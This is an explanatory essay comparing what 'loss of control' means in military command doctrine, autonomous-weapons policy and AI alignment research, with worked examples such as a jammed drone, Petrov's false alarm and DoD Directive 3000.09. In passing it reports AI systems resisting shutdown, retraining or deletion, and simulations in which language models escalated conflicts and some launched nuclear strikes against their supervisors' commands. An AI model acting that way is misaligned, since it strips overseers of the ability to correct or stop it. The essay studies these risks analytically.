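# What "loss of control" means in military doctrine, autonomous weapons policy and AI alignment research

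## What it means to have control and to lose it

"Loss of control" refers to different events in military command, the regulation of autonomous weapons, and research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). To an army officer, it may mean that orders no longer reach a unit. To a lawyer in the weapons debate, it would mean that a machine strikes without any human judgement about the target, and to an AI researcher, that a computer program works around attempts to shut it down.

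### Three communities and their terms

Armed forces exercise control through people. Orders go down a chain of command, the line of authority from the most senior commander through each lower one to the individual soldier, and reports come back up. Command and control is a commander's exercise of authority and direction over assigned forces to accomplish a mission. Because orders go out of date, a commander also states an intent, which is the purpose and desired end of the operation. Subordinates are to serve that intent when their orders no longer fit events. The operator, near the bottom of the chain, is the person who operates a weapon or a platform such as an aircraft.

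The diplomats and lawyers who debate autonomous weapons are concerned with one kind of decision, the use of force. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) traces the debate to a fear that such weapons could roam a wide area for long periods with no human supervisor to consult. Much of the debate takes place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty with 128 states parties. In November 2026 their delegates could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban, as Ziegler reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia.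 Halfway through the conference, 98 governments supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross, in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), urged states to preserve "meaningful human control", the requirement that humans keep a substantive and not merely formal role in the use of force.

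Alignment researchers study the AI systems themselves. An AI model is a program that developers produce by training it on large amounts of data instead of writing out its rules line by line, which makes its behaviour harder to predict. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and adjusting its own plan. Alignment is the match between what such a system pursues and what the people responsible for it intend. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith defines success with superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, as avoiding a "loss of control" scenario and getting the main benefits of such AI. A central worry in this field is that a system might resist correction, a problem that barely arises for a jet engine or a rifle. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay by a former risk modeller at the UK government's AI Security Institute,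 calls the expression "loss of control" "quite slippery".

### A general account of control

Comparing the three usages requires a definition that does not already belong to one of them. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) offer a reasonable candidate in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They work on AI risk, so they are not outsiders, but they build their account from management theory, control engineering and cybernetics (the study of feedback and regulation in machines, organisms and organisations). They complain that people writing about AI discuss loss of control at length without first defining control.

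They define control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" and reliably achieve them, where the goals would not have come about anyway. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of such states, that someone desires. Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does. Nor can anyone have control over faster-than-light travel, which is impossible, or over winning a fair lottery, which is possible but never reliable.

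Chin and colleagues separate the *entity* that sets a goal from the *system* it uses to reach the goal. When a person sets the temperature in a room, the person is the entity, and the thermostat and heater are the system. The two can overlap, and an entity can contain smaller entities. A delivery company, for example, has its own goals and reaches them through truck drivers, who have goals too. Chin and colleagues treat an AI program with little autonomy as only a system, but an AI agent may also count as an entity. They make no claim about whether such an agent is conscious.

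Chin and colleagues ask whether people can still get what they want, with or without power over the AI, whereas most writing on AI is about whether people can constrain it. They give the example of a farmer who has a full barn but goes hungry because he cannot cook.

### The jammed drone

Suppose a battalion commander needs to know whether enemy vehicles cross a certain bridge during the night. An operator at a ground station steers an unarmed patrol drone above the bridge by radio and watches its video. When an enemy jammer blocks the data link, onboard software starts flying the drone, following a rule its programmers wrote for this situation. Chin and colleagues set four requirements for determining whether anyone has lost control.

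**Setting and resetting goals.** To have control, an entity has to be able to choose goals and replace them when they fail or stop being worthwhile. Goals form a hierarchy, from broad strategic ones down to concrete operational ones, and clinging to a lower goal can defeat a higher one. A tourist who refuses to leave a blocked road to the airport misses the flight and loses the holiday. After the jamming starts, the commander can still abandon aerial surveillance and send a foot patrol, but the operator can no longer give the drone a new goal. If the commander decides at three o'clock that the bridge no longer matters, the drone keeps pursuing the old goal.

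Control requires a working loop in which the system senses its surroundings, decides what to do and intervenes, repeating these steps until it reaches the goal. Any of the steps can fail. A truck driver may have the sun in his eyes, be too drunk to react, or press a brake pedal that does nothing. Jamming a drone breaks the operator's loop in two places, because no video arrives and no steering command gets through. The operator's judgement is unimpaired, but he has no video to base decisions on. The drone's camera, software and control surfaces may form a second loop that keeps running without a human in it.

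**Enough variety of response.** A control loop can function and still have too few responses for its surroundings. Under the law of requisite variety, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby set out in 1956, a system needs a range of responses that matches the range of disturbances it meets. A heater that copes with mild winters fails in a blizzard, and a missile defence that can stop any one missile may fail against a thousand at once. Chin and colleagues distinguish intrinsic variety (what a system can do) from effective variety (what it will do as configured). If the drone's radio could hop to a clear frequency but someone has switched that function off, the function is part of the drone's intrinsic variety but not its effective variety. The battalion's variety also includes using a second drone or a soldier with binoculars.

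**Sufficient alignment of the parts.** Two goals are aligned if pursuing one helps to achieve the other, and misaligned if pursuing one puts the other at risk. They need not be identical. A driver's wish to learn the guitar in the evenings is no problem for the delivery company. "Alignment" here is broader than in AI research, because it covers drivers and departments as well as software. In the drone example, alignment depends on the rule for a lost link. A rule to fly home protects the aircraft but leaves the bridge unobserved. A rule to stay, record and return at dawn provides the information, but late and at greater risk to the aircraft. The software works as designed under either rule. The programmers chose the rule long before that night, but which rule is aligned depends on whether the commander then values the information or the aircraft more.

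Greater variety also makes alignment harder. A company that gives its drivers wide discretion lets them handle a closed road, but also gives them more ways to work against the company. Software that gave the drone more discretion would help it cope with jamming, but would also give it more ways to do something the commander never wanted.

### Whose control, and at what level

An operator may lose control of a drone watching a bridge while the commander can still find out what crosses it, provided a patrol arrives in time. Chin and colleagues consider this situation normal and hold that a statement about control is incomplete until it names who has control and at what level of goals. They define *f*(*g*, *s*) as "yes" when *g* is a plausible goal and *s* is a system good enough to reach it reliably. An entity is in control of *g* if *f*(*g*, *s*) is "yes" for some system *s* available to it.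 It may therefore control *g* without controlling a sub-goal *h*. In the example, *g* is knowing what crosses the bridge and *h* is keeping the drone above it.

In the converse case, a driver steals the truck and everything in it. He has excellent control of the truck, but the company has lost control of its deliveries. The *Titanic* shows how a loss at one level can lead to losses at higher levels. The ship would have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the collision opened five. Even then, with enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, the passengers would probably have reached New York late but alive. Survivors lost their belongings and arrived late, while others drowned, so the same event caused different losses for different people.

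Control also comes in degrees. Sahoo (2026) argues this for military AI agents in *The Controllability Trap* and proposes a "Control Quality Score", a composite figure that would track human control in real time. A falling score would trigger stronger responses, but someone would still have to decide whose control it measures.

### Five questions for any definition

Definitions of control from different fields often look compatible because each leaves something out. Five questions show how they differ, and the general account already contains distinctive answers to them.

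1. **Who holds control?** For Chin and colleagues it can be anything able to set goals: a person, a company, a state, even humanity as a whole, and possibly an AI agent.
2. **Over what?** Over the achievement of goals. Power over a machine or a subordinate is useful only so far as it serves them.
3. **By what means?** Through the four requirements. Direct commands are one option, but constraints and incentives also count, as when a company pays a bonus for punctual delivery.
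4. **What counts as losing it?** Failure of any of the requirements means that some control has gone, even if no harm follows.
5. **To whom or what does it pass?** Possibly to nobody. The jamming crew has got what it wanted without ever steering the drone, and the onboard software has inherited the flying but not the commander's purpose. Chin and colleagues say the same of AI, which can disrupt people enough to cost them control without gaining any itself.

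### Is the definition too broad?

An obvious objection is that this account treats ordinary failure as loss of control. Chin and colleagues' own everyday examples support the objection, since they include missed trains, damaged goods and lost elections. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) instead grades events by severity and persistence. It classes minor harm as "deviation" and reserves the strict sense of the term for events that are maximally severe and permanent. A jammed patrol drone would rank very low on that scale.

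Chin and colleagues reply that losing control is common and often harmless. A driver may skid, recover and arrive safely. They think it matters more whether a failure is recoverable or spreads upward until it destroys the entity, so the sensible aim is to build systems that absorb partial failures. This position is coherent, but it concedes the point that people can no longer judge how alarmed to be from the phrase "loss of control" alone. They need a separate measure of the consequences.

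The account is also somewhat imprecise about when control is lost. By its own notation, an entity can be in control and still occasionally miss a goal, because reliability does not mean certainty. A punctual commuter who misses one train has therefore not lost control of getting to work, although the list of everyday cases suggests otherwise. The stricter reading, that control is lost only when the means stop being reliable, seems better. On that reading, one lost data link does not show that a unit that planned for it has lost control. But Chin and colleagues leave the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to the context and to whoever sets the goal, so lower expectations make it easier to claim control. An army that expects to lose a third of its drones to jamming can lose them and remain in control.

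### Can one lose what one never had?

Lee, an engineer, raises a more radical objection in *Are We Losing Control?* (2021). He questions who "we" refers to, and finds it absurd that 7.8 billion people could jointly control anything. He also rejects what he calls digital creationism, the belief that technology results from deliberate design. In his view, software engineers are closer to agents of mutation in a Darwinian process. Existing tools and languages shape what engineers build more than the engineers' own decisions do, and users and the surrounding culture determine which products survive and spread. Technology also changes people, who change technology in turn, so conditions keep shifting as people try to steer it. Lee concludes that we are not losing control, because we never had it. He thinks people can only nudge the process, though he grants that gentle nudges can change the course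 of something very large.

Chin and colleagues cite this argument but don't answer it directly. They come closest when they reply to Watson and Brezovec, who hold that outsiders can perturb a social system but never command it. Chin and colleagues think the recommended substitutes for control, such as observing how a system behaves and shaping its conditions, look very much like indirect control. They also deny that anyone ever has absolute control. A shepherd with a dog, for example, can move a flock without directing each sheep.

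The same reply counters part of Lee's argument. If nudges reliably bring the supertanker to the intended harbour, the crew is in control by Chin and colleagues' definition, and could lose that ability. Chin and colleagues cite the ozone layer as an example of humanity acting together. Scientists detected the thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer has gradually begun to recover. That is one success on a problem with an identifiable cause, and it does not show that anyone steers the development of technology as a whole, which was Lee's subject. His doubt applies much less to the battalion commander, who had a definite goal and a dependable way of reaching it until the jamming began.

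## Control in military command doctrine

Military doctrine is official guidance on how armed forces intend to fight, which officers apply with judgement. It contains several definitions of control. A battalion commander whose drone's radio link failed would have lost control under some of these definitions but not others.

### The official definitions

The American definition of command and control comes from joint doctrine, which covers all the armed services. It specifies a "properly designated" commander and covers both assigned and temporarily attached forces. An older version, still in the US standards institute NIST's glossary entry *Command and Control*, has a second sentence about the people, equipment and procedures that a commander uses. The shorter definition omits that sentence and describes only a relationship between a commander and a force.

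Control on its own is weaker than command. It is an authority, possibly short of full command, over some of the activities of a subordinate or other organisation. Operational control is a widely used grade of it. A commander who has it may organise and employ forces, assign tasks, set objectives and give whatever direction the mission needs. A general with operational control of a borrowed squadron can decide which targets it attacks, but the squadron's discipline and administration normally stay with its own service. Joint vocabulary also has a much blunter sense of the word: physical or psychological pressure that someone applies to make an agent or group respond as directed. ("Agent" here means a person.)

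These are the public wordings, and the official ones may have changed. The latest edition of the *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* in The Black Vault, an online archive of government documents, dates from May 2022. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *DoD Terminology Program*, readers now need a military access card to open the full dictionary.

In August 2025, NATO reissued its main doctrine for operations, *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations*, with updates on subjects including command and control and mission command. In established NATO usage, operational control is narrower than in American usage. It lets a commander direct a unit for specific missions or tasks, usually within limits of function, time or place, but not split the unit up and employ its parts separately. In American usage, a commander with operational control may reorganise the force.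 Two allies can therefore agree that a commander has operational control of a brigade but disagree about what that commander may do with it.

All these grades of control are forms of authority. A commander loses them when a superior withdraws them, when the unit passes to another headquarters, or, in the extreme case, when the troops mutiny. If the radio is jammed, the battalion commander still has the authority to direct the drone and its operator but temporarily cannot exercise it.

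### Control as feedback

The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) describes command as the authority a person holds and control as the "regulation of forces and warfighting functions" (such as intelligence, fires and supply) to accomplish the mission in line with the commander's intent. Control helps a commander compare the actual situation with the desired one and decide whether to adjust the plan. The Army considers command more an art and control more a science, because a staff can measure things like fuel consumption and rates of march. It has since been revising other manuals for drone warfare, and updated its main manual on operations in March 2025, according to its *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve 'drone dominance'*.

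The U.S. Marine Corps' *Command and Control*, a 1996 manual that the Corps still lists as current, goes further by proposing that control is feedback, the continuous flow of information about the situation that comes back to the commander and shapes the next decision. Only command runs downwards, from the commander to the troops, whereas on the traditional view both do. The manual's notes cite Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, the field from which Chin and colleagues also drew their control loop.

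On this account, a gunner may control a gun and a pilot may control an aircraft, but a flight leader hardly controls how the other pilots fly, and a general does not control a squad under fire. The Marine Corps calls it a "delusion" to think that anyone controls the enemy or the situation. It compares good command to the willing cooperation of a basketball team rather than to a chess player's power over the pieces.

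A fictional battle at the start of the manual illustrates the difference. Lieutenant Connors reports that the hill she has orders to attack is deserted. Her company insists on the scheduled bombardment anyway, and she takes the empty hill on time, without casualties but to no purpose. Elsewhere, Captain Takashima learns by radio that one of his platoons has joined a neighbouring company in the middle of a fight. He is about to object, but accepts the change because the fight is that company's. By the traditional standard, Connors's battalion has excellent control and Takashima has lost control of a platoon, but the U.S. Marine Corps clearly prefers Takashima's approach.

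If control is feedback, a commander can lose it even when the radios work and every soldier obeys, because information may stop coming back or come back false. The U.S. Army warns that commanders who make subordinates reluctant to share bad news will work from faulty assumptions. Enemies can also attack this flow of information. China and Russia have developed strategies to disrupt the US military's ability to make decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *What Is Command and Control?*.

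### Mission command step by step

Both services prefer to give subordinates wide latitude, an approach known as mission command. It goes back to the Prussian army, whose reformers concluded after a defeat by Napoleon that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of that staff in 1857, thought no plan was reliable beyond the first clash with the enemy's main force, and he wanted commanders to issue only the most essential orders.

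The process starts with the commander's intent, a short paragraph that the commander writes personally. It gives the purpose and desired end, and may also list key tasks. Soldiers two levels below the commander should be able to remember it. In April 1864 Ulysses Grant instructed William Sherman by letter to break up Joseph Johnston's army and damage the Confederacy's war resources. He left the method to Sherman but asked to see a plan. In a reply dated six days later, Sherman restated the aim and concluded that he must keep Johnston too busy to send troops against anyone else.

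Commanders delegate by issuing orders that state the results they want and leave the method to subordinates. In each phase, they decide again how much freedom to allow, based on the risk, the unit's training, the level of trust and how legally or ethically ambiguous the situation is. For example, the landing phase of an air assault needs precise coordination, while a pursuit needs little. Commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility, so they still answer for what their subordinates do.

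When events depart from the plan, the Army wants subordinates to exercise "disciplined initiative". They follow their orders until they realise that the orders no longer suit the situation, and then have a duty to act on their own to achieve the commander's intent. They must consider whether the benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting the coordination of the wider operation, and contact the commander first if time permits. If they cannot get through, they must depart from the orders. When in doubt, they should act, provided they can stay within the intent. The Army still quotes its 1941 field regulations, under which inaction deserved more severe censure than an error of judgement.

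Finally, the subordinate reports the move as soon as possible so that the commander can support it, stop it or adjust the rest of the force. Without that report, headquarters would be planning with outdated information about the battle.

The Army's favourite example is Sicily in July 1943, when winds of up to 40 knots scattered American paratroopers far from their drop zones. Instead of spending hours trying to regroup, small groups cut communication lines, set up roadblocks and attacked any enemy positions they found. The most exaggerated German reports gave ten times the actual number of paratroopers.

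The German army restricted its officers' initiative during the advance through the Ardennes in May 1940, but expected them to show it continuously at the river Meuse only days later. During the march, some commanders disregarded their assigned routes and risked disrupting the march tables on which the whole column depended. General von Kleist blamed independent decisions by lower-level leaders and threatened offenders with the death penalty if matters got worse. Heinz Guderian, a corps commander who had repeatedly disobeyed Kleist, offered to resign in a later dispute and was surprised when Kleist accepted.

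### A subordinate who breaks the order

Suppose a lieutenant has orders to hold a bridge until noon so that the rest of her battalion can withdraw across it. By ten o'clock everyone has crossed, her radio is dead, and she sees enemy vehicles heading for a ford upstream. Because the commander's stated purpose was to get the battalion away safely, she leaves the bridge, blocks the ford and sends a runner with the news.

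If control is authority, it is intact, because the battalion commander has the same right to direct the lieutenant at eleven as at nine. If control is pressure to respond as directed, it has failed. Under the Army's definition control holds, since the lieutenant is still regulating her force in line with the intent, and she would have failed in her duty by staying. The Marine Corps' definition fits the case least well, because the commander has no feedback from the ford until the runner arrives, and therefore no control over what happens there, although the lieutenant's own feedback loop works well.

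The Army's favourable judgement depends on her having read the intent correctly. If the commander secretly wanted the bridge for a counterattack that afternoon, the same move would have wrecked the plan. And before the runner arrives, headquarters cannot distinguish a lieutenant who is serving the intent from one who has fled, because both have left the bridge. What tips the balance is what the commander already knows about her. (Refusing an unlawful order is a separate problem, since there the subordinate rejects the purpose too.)

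### Airspace, fires and lost links

Some tasks leave little room for initiative. Two pilots approaching each other in cloud, for example, cannot each act on their own interpretation of the commander's intent. The U.S. Marine Corps therefore sets apart the more technical kinds of control, such as air traffic and the coordination of supporting fire, and notes that only computers are fast enough for some of them, such as guiding a missile in flight.

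Airspace controllers use two methods. Under positive control, a controller identifies, tracks and directs each aircraft by electronic means such as radar and radio. Under procedural control, everyone follows rules agreed in advance. One such rule normally keeps aeroplanes above a set altitude and leaves the air below it to helicopters. Under a similar rule for artillery, guns may fire at targets beyond a coordinated fire line at any time without further coordination, as long as the targets are within the boundaries of the headquarters that drew the line. In close air support, a controller on the ground may clear each attack individually or give the aircrew blanket clearance for several attacks within set restrictions.

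A controller who loses radar tracking or radio contact loses positive control. Procedural control still works in that case because it doesn't require live communication. It fails when someone breaks the rules or the rules no longer fit the traffic, and the failure can go unnoticed until there is an accident.

Lost-link procedures extend procedural control to uncrewed aircraft. Before take-off, the operator loads a route for the aircraft to fly if the command signal disappears. Typically, it flies to a chosen point and circles while it tries to reconnect. If that fails, it flies home and lands, or comes down in an empty area. In US civil airspace, it can transmit transponder code 7400 to alert controllers that its pilot has lost the link. Controllers who know the route can keep other traffic away from it.

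The procedure does not always work. In September 2009 the US Air Force lost contact with an MQ-9 Reaper, an armed drone, over Afghanistan. The drone stayed on a course that would have taken it out of Afghan airspace, so the Air Force sent a crewed fighter to bring it down. The operator had lost control of the drone, but the Air Force kept some control over where it ended up by destroying it.

### An AI agent as a subordinate

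A lost-link routine contains orders but no intent. An AI agent, which can revise its own plan, might come closer to the lieutenant at the ford. The argument for commanding one in the same way has four premises:

1. Commanders already control subordinates whose actions they neither see nor direct from minute to minute.
2. They do it by stating an intent, setting limits and relying on the subordinate to respect both and report back.
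3. An AI agent can take in an intent and limits, change its plan when events require it, and report.
4. Whatever makes a human subordinate reliable enough for this has a workable counterpart in the agent.

If all four hold, a commander can control an AI agent without approving each step. The account of how commanders work with people is sound, since it is mission command in brief. But the Marine Corps accepts loose control partly because commanders could not turn people into mindless robots even if they wanted to. They can often control a machine more tightly, for example by having a drone fly a fixed route when its link fails. Loose control over software therefore has to be justified by its own benefits, mainly speed and resistance to jamming, and not by the fact that commanders control people loosely.

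It is less clear whether an AI agent can understand intent. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025) argued that AI systems could not yet interpret intent accurately or assess the moral weight of consequences. They wanted humans to be able to redirect or stop such systems at every level, and wanted immediate human approval to be required for choosing and engaging targets. They cited references for the claim about intent but did not test it themselves. The claim dates from September 2025 and may be out of date because AI changes quickly.

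By May 2026 their emphasis had changed. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, they described the rule that no machine may use lethal force without human approval as a solution "as obvious as it is wrong". They argue that by the time a human is asked to approve lethal force, software has already positioned the forces and ranked the targets. They propose building the commander's intent into the software beforehand.

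The model represents an agent's behaviour as a mixture of slow and fast components. Intent and policy limits change slowly (low frequency), while reactions to local events change fast (high frequency). *A*(*f*) describes the agent's activity at each frequency *f*. A weighting function, *W*(*f*), represents the commander's authority by strengthening or damping each frequency. Applying *W* to *A* gives the resulting behaviour, *S*(*f*). The weighting preserves the slow components, which define the mission, and adjusts the fast ones to the circumstances.

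The scheme is clear enough as a metaphor, but it is not yet an engineering method. Annett and Giordano do not explain how to measure the frequency of a decision, and their figure caption uses *S* for supervisory constraints instead of the resulting behaviour. The scheme also seems to miss the most worrying case. An agent that misunderstands the intent and pursues its mistake for hours produces slow, stable behaviour, which the weighting preserves.

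Delegation to humans also depends on shared training, mutual trust and the possibility of punishment. Training gives officers a common language and familiarity with each other's habits, so a short phrase can replace a detailed order. Developers train AI models too, and a unit can rehearse with one. The closest counterpart to officers' shared training may be among copies of one model, which have identical training and would tend to interpret an order the same way. But they would also tend to misinterpret it the same way, so they may be less likely to catch each other's errors than human officers, who make different mistakes.

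Commanders and subordinates have to trust each other. Subordinates take risks because they expect the commander to stand by them after an honest mistake, and a machine presumably does not need that reassurance. The commander's trust in the subordinate is harder to replace. The U.S. Army bases it on competence, character and commitment, which people demonstrate over time and through shared hardship. Tests can show that an agent is competent in conditions like those of the test, but they are much weaker evidence of how it will act in conditions nobody thought to test, where a commander relies on a lieutenant's character.

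Of the means of military control, punishment has the weakest counterpart in AI. The Army considers the legal power to enforce orders one of the things that distinguish a military commander from other leaders and managers. Engineers can retrain or delete a model, which may well fix the problem. But the prospect would deter a system only if it cared about its future, and that might also give it a reason to resist being retrained or deleted.

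A defender of the argument could reply that punishing the subordinate was never essential, because commanders remain responsible however much authority they delegate. This is a fair point about law, but it is less convincing about the commander's influence over the agent. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) argues that greater autonomy moves human authority upstream, to the design, programming and authorisation of a system. Authority then spreads across designers, commanders and operators, and command and control becomes less coherent. A court-martial might therefore convict a commander who had little influence over how the agent understood the order.

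So the last premise is the weakest, but how much that matters depends on the task. The Army decides how much freedom of action to give a subordinate by how much risk it can accept. An imperfectly understood agent may be good enough for a patrol over a bridge, where a mistake soon becomes apparent and the commander can send someone on foot.

### Nuclear weapons: always and never

Nuclear weapons are at the opposite extreme, where the advice to act when in doubt would be disastrous. They must always work when a legitimate authority orders their use, since otherwise they deter nobody, and they must never work otherwise. Control therefore fails if a weapon goes off through accident, theft, a rogue officer or a false alarm, or if a genuine order doesn't get through, perhaps because the first strike killed the people who could give it. Nuclear specialists often call the assurance that weapons will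 work when ordered "positive control" and the prevention of unauthorised use "negative control", so "positive control" has a different meaning here than it does in airspace.

The best-known safeguard on the "never" side is the permissive action link, a lock built into a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. President Kennedy ordered such locks in June 1962 for American nuclear weapons in Europe, some of which were at the bases of allied forces. Early models were mechanical or electromechanical combination locks. Later ones are electronic and shut a user out after too many wrong attempts. Unlike mission command, which relies on officers to act on their commander's intent, these locks make authority a physical condition for using the weapon. An officer who has the weapon, the crew and a perfect grasp of the commander's intent still cannot use it without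 the code.

Each such safeguard adds a way for a genuine order to fail. Suppose, for illustration, that two officers must act together to launch, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of going rogue and a 1 per cent chance of failing to carry out a valid order, independently of the other. With one officer, both kinds of failure would have a probability of 1 per cent. With two, an unauthorised launch requires both to go rogue, so its probability falls to 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 per cent. But either officer can now block a valid order, so the probability of that rises to 1 − 0.99², or about 2 per cent. The large reduction in the risk of unauthorised launch depends on the officers' errors being independent, and two people who look at the same false alarm may both believe it.

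Britain's missile submarines can fire without a code from ashore. Each carries a sealed letter in which the prime minister tells the captain what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letter serves as a statement of commander's intent for a captain who has no superiors left to contact.

### Petrov's decision

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The computer reported the launch of one American missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real attack would hardly begin with five missiles and that he distrusted the new system, but he admitted that he had not been certain. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches.

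Petrov had no authority to launch anything or to forbid a launch, so control in the sense of authority was not at issue. He was part of the feedback to the leadership. The satellites produced a false warning, and he did not pass it on as genuine. By the Marine Corps' definition, this preserved his superiors' control over Soviet forces.

Mission command does not fully fit Petrov's case, because he was not cut off from his superiors, and an officer who can reach them should normally give them the facts and let them judge. In his favour, the warning system was meant to tell the leadership whether an attack was under way, and he correctly reported that none was. Had the five missiles been real, the same report would have used up several of the few minutes the Soviet Union had to respond, and it would count as a failure on the "always" side.

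It is fairer to judge his rule of thumb over many alarms. Suppose a system produces one false alarm a year and the chance of a real surprise attack is one in a thousand a year. Even if the system never misses an attack, it will produce about a thousand false alarms for each true one. An officer who doubts every alarm will then be right nearly every time, but all the harm from his scepticism will come on the one occasion when he is wrong. How much weight to give that harm depends on what the weapons are for, which no duty officer can settle.

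Officers in Petrov's position may increasingly work with AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that the US strategy for linking command networks across the services relies on AI to organise and analyse incoming information, and that one of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command and control. The paper also describes simulations by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models played national decision-makers. All five escalated conflicts, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. In later simulations by Xu and colleagues with 12 newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. These were role-playing exercises with models that are now old, and none of the models had Petrov's job. But they show that a model can disobey the wording of an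 order without serving its intent, which the lieutenant's commander had to worry about.

### Commitments to human control

Several governments have promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear use, but their promises cover different stages of the process. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement does not cover the warning on which a president would base that decision, and it created no treaty or inspections.

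US law deals mainly with what happens around and after the decision. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, passed in December 2024, makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checking of messages from command authorities and the principle that carrying out a presidential decision requires positive human action. The provision is a statement of policy and carries no penalty. The Biden administration made a broader commitment in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, promising a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision. "Informing" would cover Petrov's work. However, a posture review is the policy of one administration, and the next can replace it.

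A UN General Assembly resolution from late 2025 addresses the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. It calls on nuclear-armed states to keep such systems under human control and oversight, and not to let them independently initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons. The resolution is not binding, and the United States and Russia both voted against it.

Verification is the hardest part. Fujimoto and Benz recount that inspectors under an earlier treaty measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from the outwardly identical but legal SS-25. No comparable measurement can show an outside inspector whether an officer judged a warning independently or merely repeated a program's conclusion.

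## Control in the US directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's policy on weapons that can choose their own targets, Directive 3000.09, also depends on human judgement. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced a version from 2012. Its central rule is that a weapon's design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 US government white paper that describes the word as flexible, because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. The time available for judgement can range from seconds, when a ship's crew has to stop a missile, to days, when planners choose a target for a raid.

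The directive binds only the Department of Defense, which since September 2025 has also used the name Department of War. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the directive does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has flown armed drones.

### Three classes of weapon

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target, however simple or advanced the software is.

- A **semi-autonomous** weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still find and track candidates, rank the chosen targets, time the shot and home in. Some missiles lock on to a target only after launch. They belong here if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that the missile's sensor will see only the chosen target when it switches on.
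- An **autonomous** weapon can select and engage targets by itself once activated.
- An **operator-supervised autonomous** weapon can do the same, but an operator is able to step in and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. It is a kind of autonomous weapon, not a halfway house.

The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on what counts as a specific group of targets. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a particular model of tank does not. The department added this definition in 2023. Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the original directive, considers it the most significant clarification in the new text (*NOTEWORTHY*, 2023).

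The directive still leaves hard cases. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a brigade sending a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones could tell those tanks from any others, they would arguably still be pursuing the group that an operator selected. They probably can't, and a swarm that attacks any tanks it finds in the area is selecting targets by type, which makes it autonomous. The tanks' movement could therefore change the weapon's class while it is in flight.

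A weapon's classification also depends on its intended use. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. Under the 2023 directive, a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes counts as autonomous for review purposes, even if units normally use the semi-autonomous mode.

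### Reviews, exemptions and the waiver

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding (operational use). Two of the three are the same both times: the under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. An approved weapon has to go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially.

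Four groups of weapons are exempt:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
2. Supervised weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks. They may select only equipment as targets, such as incoming missiles, and not people.
3. Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by attacking only equipment.
4. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of electronic attack.

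These weapons still go through the normal process for buying and testing weapons, including a legal review.

In cases of urgent military need, the 2023 directive lets any one of the four reviewing officials ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior reviews. The 2012 version named the requesting officials jointly and did not allow a waiver of the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits this restriction, although a separate paragraph, which the clause does not cite, still requires the services to conduct legal reviews. Congress has since required the department to notify it of any waiver.

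It is unclear how often anyone has used this process. A department spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, and in January 2023 an official declined to discuss individual weapons with civil society groups. In 2022 Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, wrote that no part of the department had tried to get a weapon through the review. He took this as proof that the review was rigorous. It may also show that the services avoided building weapons that would need it. Kahn (2023) reports in *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* that some leaders in the department treated the review as a bureaucratic barrier. A law for fiscal year 2025 requires annual reports to Congress through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

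### The human in the loop

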